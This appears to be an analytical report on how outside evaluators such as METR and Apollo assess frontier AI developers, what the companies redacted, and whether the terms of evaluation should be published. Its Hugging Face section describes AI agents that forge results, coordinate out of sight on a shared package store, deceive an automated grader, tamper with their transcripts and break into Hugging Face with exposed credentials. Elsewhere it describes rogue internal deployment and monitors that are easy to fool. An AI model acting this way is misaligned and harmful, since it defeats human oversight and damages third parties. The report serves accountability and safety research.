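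Anthropic used the right heavily. The November report was covered by different terms from those in October, but a reader who knew only the October terms might reasonably have thought that Anthropic had broken its word within three weeks. METR avoided this confusion by putting the redaction terms at the top of the report. Every evaluator should do the same, because readers can't tell which terms applied from the names of the evaluator and the company alone.

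### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor gets a different selection.

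Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Besides the claim about internal use, they will assess whether training gave models an incentive for subversion, whether demanding tests can elicit it, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can examine relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and read records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The records include the model's reasoning, where available, and the rewards it received. This is substantial access for Apollo's question, since the rewards are where one would look for an incentive to misbehave.

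Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

The rules on contact with staff are stricter. Apollo's researchers can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest names. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that follow-up questions about confidential information must go through OpenAI.

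Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also say that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If the records were outside its scope, it could ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer said.

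There is a decent argument for attestation, since engineers misremember things and a casual remark is a poor basis for a public accusation. A formal statement also puts the company on record, which makes a later contradiction more damaging. The rule about unapproved employees is much harder to defend. OpenAI would hear about a conversation before it properly began, so most people who wanted to report a problem quietly would probably say nothing.

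Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal deployment and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo was unable to assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Outside readers may therefore see a conclusion with only a description of the missing evidence, and have to take Apollo's judgement largely on trust.

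METR's first project looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second project would test whether OpenAI's monitors recognise misbehaviour, but METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A further project of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also look at how test results affect the decision to release a model.

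Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer while giving the public little information about whether they are safe.

The table compares the four arrangements that most resemble outside assessment. Slack is the messaging service in which OpenAI's employees discuss their work.

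| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Not given | Not given |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Not given; covers one training run | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Open | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Relevant code, training data, training records and checkpoints | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for the run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety-case documents |
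| Closed | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Slack; anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods | Slack; anything outside the run | Slack; information on release decisions until the 2027 project |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest names | None mentioned | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
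| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Not given | No results about internal-only models |
| Approval before publication | No | Not for conclusions; attestation for what staff say | Not given | Not given |
| Conflict rules | METR's policy of disclosing conflicts it cannot remove | Disclosure, under OpenAI's principles | METR's policy and OpenAI's principles | Disclosure, under OpenAI's principles |

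The row on conflicts of interest is the weakest. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports, and OpenAI's principles also call for disclosure. Readers can then see that an evaluator has some connection with the company, but disclosure doesn't prevent the evaluator from taking a job there, or at a competitor, soon after the report comes out.

### Is this employee-like access?

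The pilot does not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". An employee would normally have Slack and be able to discuss company business with colleagues without approval.

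Von Arx's more important argument is that employees tell an evaluator what the evaluator has missed, so limiting contact with them can leave blind spots. The Hugging Face investigation supports this. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data and asked about them. They had seen enough of the record to notice the gaps, which is less likely when the company has chosen the material in advance.

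Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks were the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. In its September document, OpenAI also wanted assessors to ask whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. Transluce's planned work on release decisions comes closest, but it will not start until 2027.

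Former employees were harsher. Mikita Balesni, who left OpenAI that autumn, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, given what Altman had already promised, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which retells NPR's coverage, reports his view that OpenAI treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, so he is hardly neutral, but the published terms support the complaint.

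OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. On X, Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

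The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR access a month earlier. Ahmad's point is stronger, because six specialists with the training records may learn more about a question such as whether training rewarded subversion than a general team with broad access to the company. A narrow project also has a clear end, so readers can tell whether the evaluator finished it. But these are reasons for a different kind of evaluation from the one Altman promised. If OpenAI now thinks focused projects are better, it could say so and explain who will check its conduct as a company.

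OpenAI presented the pilot as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. He still hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Apollo also called its pilot a first step towards broader access and disclosure.

### The other companies

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the same accord as Anthropic and OpenAI. It is one page long, and Reuters reports that it did not specify how independent evaluations should be conducted, so a company could sign it without settling any of the terms in the table.

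Google and Meta both took part in a pilot run by METR, an outside evaluator, in early 2026. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report noted. The pilot lasted only a month, so it is a precedent for giving outsiders access to internal models, but not for having a permanent team of them in a company's offices.

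METR also names Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but not SpaceXAI, Nvidia or Microsoft. Those three may have arrangements with other evaluators. Musk has publicly proposed that competitors test each other's models before release. This would need separate terms, and the fear of leaked trade secrets that held up the October talks would be much greater if the evaluator worked for a rival.

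## What have evaluators found from inside, and what was withheld?

METR published three major reports in 2026 that drew on access inside frontier developers. It found that AI agents could plausibly start running at these companies without anyone's knowledge, that OpenAI's agents had organised the Hugging Face break-in among themselves, and that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions each time, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had most persuaded METR of the speed-up.

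### The four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 assessed whether the AI agents that companies use for their own work could turn against them. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* says that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that each company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version.

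METR looked at means, motive and opportunity, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that a small "rogue deployment" was plausible at these companies. This means that some of their internal agents might have had both the means and a reason to keep working on their own without anyone knowing.

Some of the evidence about motive came from cheating. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary and so only a rough guide, counts 44 documented incidents of misbehaviour and reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. An agent that cheats will break its instructions to get a result, and extra computing power or weaker controls would often help it get one, though it isn't necessarily planning an escape.

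The evidence about opportunity depended on placing a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic. He found that agents had very broad permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring, and that the monitors were easy to fool. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he also found the models comically bad at key parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage.

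The main conclusion applies to the four companies as a group, so a regulator or customer can't use it to identify which one has the weakest controls. The report also concentrated on agents that deliberately cause harm inside a company and left out slower, less direct ways of undermining human control. It went out of date quickly. METR published it two months after the assessment ended, and less than two months later a more capable model was at the centre of a real attack.

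### What the agents did to Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages.

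METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board in five days. They soon learned to forge the flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they divided up the work of deceiving the grader. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, while others tried to tamper with logs or the grading.

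The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and later found that uploading a malicious dataset could make the company's servers leak data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to help, and about 700 eventually took part. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the other agents.

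In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI agrees that an internal research model was mainly responsible, and adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, accounted for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view.

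The agents also tampered with evidence that an investigator would rely on. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% managed to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, apparently aimed at the grader rather than at people. But METR was reading the same transcripts, so it could not rule out subtler tampering.

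### How two days became six

OpenAI and METR agreed on the investigation on 29 July and planned for two days on site. The team had two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion's known steps. This method is a sensible start, but it is likely to miss agents that did something nobody had thought to search for.

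The team returned on 5 and 6 August to run more experiments and to ask how OpenAI had put the data together. After the team noted in its second draft report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back again on 15 and 16 August. This time OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by the much simpler test of whether the agent had interacted with the main message board. The two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts.

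METR could check the transcripts for gaps because the message board was a separate record of the same events. Agents wrote all the messages, so if no transcript shows a given message being written, part of the record is missing. METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. It concluded that the agents in the final dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some of their transcripts were incomplete, so METR had a little over 90% of the activity. An investigator with only the transcripts would have had no comparable way to estimate how much was missing.

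The extra time also let the team correct at least one substantial misunderstanding. "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the team first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, the team learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name and usually referred to one that had organised much of the cheating. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. A report written after two days might have missed how much of the work one agent had coordinated.

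OpenAI still chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed. METR had recently proposed that investigations like this should also ask whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out those questions, as well as how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how it planned to prevent a repeat.

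OpenAI had said publicly that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, and that they went on to compromise more of the company's infrastructure after 13 July. Because of these exclusions, METR could not investigate either. Its report therefore covers one week in July in detail but gives readers little help in judging whether OpenAI's next model will do something similar.

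OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits METR and Redwood with informing its analysis, and the security company CrowdStrike with helping to validate key findings. METR had not seen the report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. The credit therefore does not imply that METR endorses any particular claim in the report.

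### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. AI agents did most of the reading, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The team used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, which raised the team's usage limit tenfold between the first and third visits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself a lot to read.

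The investigators caught some serious errors by the analysing agents. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific case of its analysing agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

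The broad outline is probably reliable, since the message board and the transcripts support each other. Claims about the agents' motives, or about how well they cooperated, deserve more caution. METR warns that the summaries may have been too charitable about deception and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. It thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

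### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in METR's private report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. This makes the report somewhat less vivid and METR's interpretation somewhat harder to check. OpenAI also removed details of how the internal research model was trained and used, which was probably a bigger loss, since they might have helped to explain the behaviour. METR noted these redactions in the text and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

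METR's reliance on good relationships with companies, which it explains in a footnote, influenced the report in a way that is harder to measure. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive claims.

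METR deserves credit for admitting this, since few organisations would. But readers can't tell from the admission which passages would otherwise have been different. They can reasonably trust the facts and figures, which METR vouches for, and somewhat discount the compliments, including the statement that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent".

### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

METR's autumn work at Anthropic followed an earlier disagreement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered a poor guide to the risk because of its small sample and wording. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

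In its new assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens.

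Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR estimated that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval slightly understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out uncertainty about how best to analyse the data. With other reasonable choices of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

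Anthropic had previously reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that three of these had finished training between July and October. An outsider using only public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

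METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but called that figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading of the 80% estimate, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, and was moving about twice as fast with it.

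In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Most of the benefit so far came from AI assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

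The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But some growth rates had risen again very recently, and further automation could add to the acceleration. METR reports that most of its staff on the project now think a doubling is likely, though they did not all agree.

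### Anthropic's two versions of one report

METR also reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, and could read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

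The public sentence was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But Anthropic told readers its acceleration was below two, though it privately thought it might not be. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, a phrase quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

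The difference matters because Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, said the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

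Nobody outside could have discovered this discrepancy without the private version. Anthropic could have used its redaction right to hide it, and did not.

### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's public report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

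The comparison below is based on METR's summary of the data it received, METR's published findings, and Anthropic's explanation of the redactions. It groups the evidence by subject rather than reproducing METR's table.

| What METR studied | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| Test scores, including those of unreleased models | Estimated growth rate, its uncertainty, and codenames for the unreleased models |
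| Computing power used for training | A statement that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Possible bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data | A statement that METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months; Anthropic redacted the analysis |
| Staff polls and interviews | Average self-reported productivity and a general account of the interviews |
| Private version of the August risk report | Short quotations and METR's figure of 1.97 |
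| Exactly what drives the speed-up | METR's rough estimate of AI's share, without the details |
| Description of the data itself | A shortened list |

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that its interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that, in a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. METR still described its access as unprecedented, and it spoke frequently with the two employees it believed knew most about measuring the acceleration.

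Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a good argument for withholding a new training method, but a weaker one for withholding data that would show how well METR's conclusions hold up without helping a rival copy anything. Two weeks before its stock market listing, Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons for the redactions, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted.

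### What readers can still infer

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so readers can at least take them as METR's own. Its researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research tend to diminish and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the private data. Because they had started out sceptical, this is some reason to think the data was persuasive.

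That reason is limited, though. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Someone else with the same documents might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5.

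Some of these conclusions are therefore more trustworthy than others. The doubling has the best public support, because METR published its estimate, the uncertainty around it and the effect of using alternative methods. The 80% share for AI is an informed guess that outsiders cannot reconstruct. The finding about bottlenecks matters most for predicting what happens next, but it has the weakest public support, because Anthropic redacted the analysis and METR said its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail.

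METR acknowledged that the report did not achieve "transparency on evidence", and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal on a question this important. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should ask to see the full report, which would let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence without publishing it for every competitor to see.

### Which terms made the difference?

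OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November had the same right to redact any non-public information. OpenAI mostly removed quotations and some background, while Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Such a broad right therefore gives readers very little idea of how much they will see. Narrower categories would give them a better idea. If Anthropic had been limited to the categories in its October agreement for embedded evaluators (customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture), it would probably have had to leave much more of the November report intact.

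METR's right to disclose the redactions did the most to protect readers. Without it, the November report would have looked like bold conclusions with rather thin support, and readers might have dismissed those conclusions or wrongly assumed they were seeing the full argument and evidence.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the agreed scope limited what the public learned more than redaction did. OpenAI removed little that was important to METR's answers, but the agreement had already excluded questions about training, safeguards and later events. The limit on METR's time mattered almost as much. METR got a far more complete set of transcripts on the third visit, which OpenAI chose to offer. A company with more to hide could have kept to the original two days without breaking any promise.

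Payment seems to have mattered less than one might expect. METR took no fee from OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither could threaten to withhold one. But OpenAI could decline to invite METR back, and METR's footnote shows that its investigators had this in mind as they wrote.

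## Should developers publish the terms of evaluation?

Developers should publish the terms of evaluation, with a few exceptions. Readers need the terms to judge how much weight to give a finding. Most objections to publishing them are objections to publishing the evidence behind the findings, but the terms can be published without that evidence. In November, METR was able to tell readers about Anthropic's redaction rights even though Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence.

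### Why readers need the terms

Suppose an evaluator reports that it found no sign of sabotage by a company's AI agents. This is fairly reassuring if the evaluator spent a month searching the company's logs and could publish whatever it found. It is very weak evidence if the evaluator had an ordinary account for two days and the company could block an unfavourable report. The published sentence might be identical in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the terms can't tell how strong the evidence is.

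After METR worked with early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, some observers mistakenly came to think of it as the companies' auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not audited either model. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its results would inform the decision to release. METR describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. A short public statement of the terms at the time would have made most of this correction unnecessary.

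Secret terms can also change without outsiders noticing. Publication makes changes easier to spot, as Anthropic's safety framework shows. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth "AI Safety Level" by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the framework now gave broad capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

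Readers could check both accounts because Anthropic kept the old versions on its website, along with a marked-up comparison. That helped both the company and its critic. The revision seems to have been public for about seven months before Obsolete wrote about it, so publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a change. But if the promise had been in a private contract, outsiders would have had no published text to compare.

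Finally, outsiders can compare public terms, and companies may compete to offer better ones. Most evaluators are small organisations negotiating with very rich companies, and confidential contracts prevent them from knowing what terms the others obtained. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter of minimum conditions, and more than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reports that it calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Published agreements would show which companies meet those conditions.

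This is the least certain part of the argument, because comparison could also make terms worse. A company that learns its rival gives evaluators less access might decide it has been too generous. Studies of what companies disclose voluntarily give some idea of whether comparison tends to improve terms or worsen them.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared external testing at eight AI companies in 2025. From public documents and the companies' survey answers, it recorded who had tested each company's leading model before release, what access they had, how long they tested it, and what right they had to publish. It found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

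The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats the exercise for nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, including external testing. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend on the experts' own weightings, but the descriptions of external testing are useful without the grades. The table below compares the two years.

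| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two evaluators named; could publish after company review | One evaluator named; same right to publish; nothing on financial ties |
| OpenAI | Nine named; needed approval to publish pre-release results | At least six named; same rule; statement of which have no financial ties |
| Google DeepMind | None named; up to five weeks' access | Three named; up to three weeks' access; company has final say on its summary |
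| Meta | No mention | Eight named; nothing on the right to publish |
| xAI | None named; more than five weeks' access; could publish after company review | Nothing specified |
| Z.ai | One state-linked body; could publish without approval | Company said it commissioned no such tests |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No mention | No mention |
| Mistral | Not covered | No mention |

Meta and Google disclosed more in 2026 than the year before, while xAI disclosed less and did not return the survey. Each entry concerns a different model, so a change might reflect one release rather than a new policy. In both years, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after broad internal deployment had begun. That timing looks important after the Hugging Face incident, and few readers would have guessed it from a list of evaluators.

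The institute has to take company statements as true, and its method can miss things. Under "independent review of safety evaluations" it recorded no mention for any of the nine companies, although METR had by then published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The institute probably missed these because it looked at documents about each company's leading model. A standard page of terms attached to every evaluation would make such gaps less common.

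*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched sixteen companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had met each indicator. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

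The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. All sixteen companies had joined some forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

The study measures how well an outsider can check the companies' promises, and the average score was about half of the available points. The researchers gave no points where they found no evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies carried them out. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about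 each part of it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. These cover far more than safety, including training data, computing power and the use of models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

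Scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to meet and added four companies that scored poorly. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

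Two of the 100 indicators deal with outside evaluators, covering whether a company discloses who evaluated the model before release and whom it contracted to evaluate risks. Disclosing these names is a start, but a company could do so and still give its evaluators only two days to work and keep a veto.

These results modestly support the idea that comparing companies improves their terms. When the index first asked companies for reports, in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so asking and ranking companies seems to work, although the improvement didn't last. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Publishing evaluation terms would therefore probably push the worst companies towards the middle, but wouldn't make companies compete for the best terms.

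### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers worry most about rivals, who could learn something useful from some terms. OpenAI's November announcement revealed that the company was conducting its largest reinforcement learning run so far. A detailed scope might also reveal a new model design or a release date, but a company can use a codename for the model or publish the scope after release. Most other terms have no commercial value. Knowing that Transluce had six weeks or that METR may dispute redactions wouldn't help a competitor train a better model.

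The risk that evaluators will leak what they see comes from their access, and is the same whether or not the terms are published. Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular reviews of who has access to what, security tests or audits at least once a year, and automatic escalation of alerts that nobody has resolved within twelve hours. But in August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. A developer might reasonably respond by asking for tighter security, but the incidents give it no new reason to withhold terms such as the length of METR's visit.

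More seriously, a published agreement that lists the monitoring systems an evaluator will not examine might show an intruder, or an AI agent with internet access, where to look for weaknesses. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. It recommends that developers publish their policies for scaling up models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing risks, though they need not share everything about the models themselves.

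Wang and colleagues similarly concede that publishing every measure used to protect model weights could undermine security. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero in this area, but for each indicator at least one company had given public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, already publish the terms while keeping dangerous findings secret. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI publicly offered $25,000 for the first universal method of getting past GPT-5.5's biological safeguards on all five test questions. It announced the dates and how to take part, but required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 and lets participants disclose that its private programme exists and that they belong to it. Companies that can publish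 terms for strangers trying to extract dangerous biological advice should also be able to publish the terms on which METR reads their logs.

### Would publication spoil the tests?

Publishing an evaluation agreement gives the company no extra help in staging good behaviour. If a company knows that an evaluator will check its monitoring alerts in March, its staff may answer alerts unusually promptly that month, but the company already knows the schedule from negotiating the agreement.

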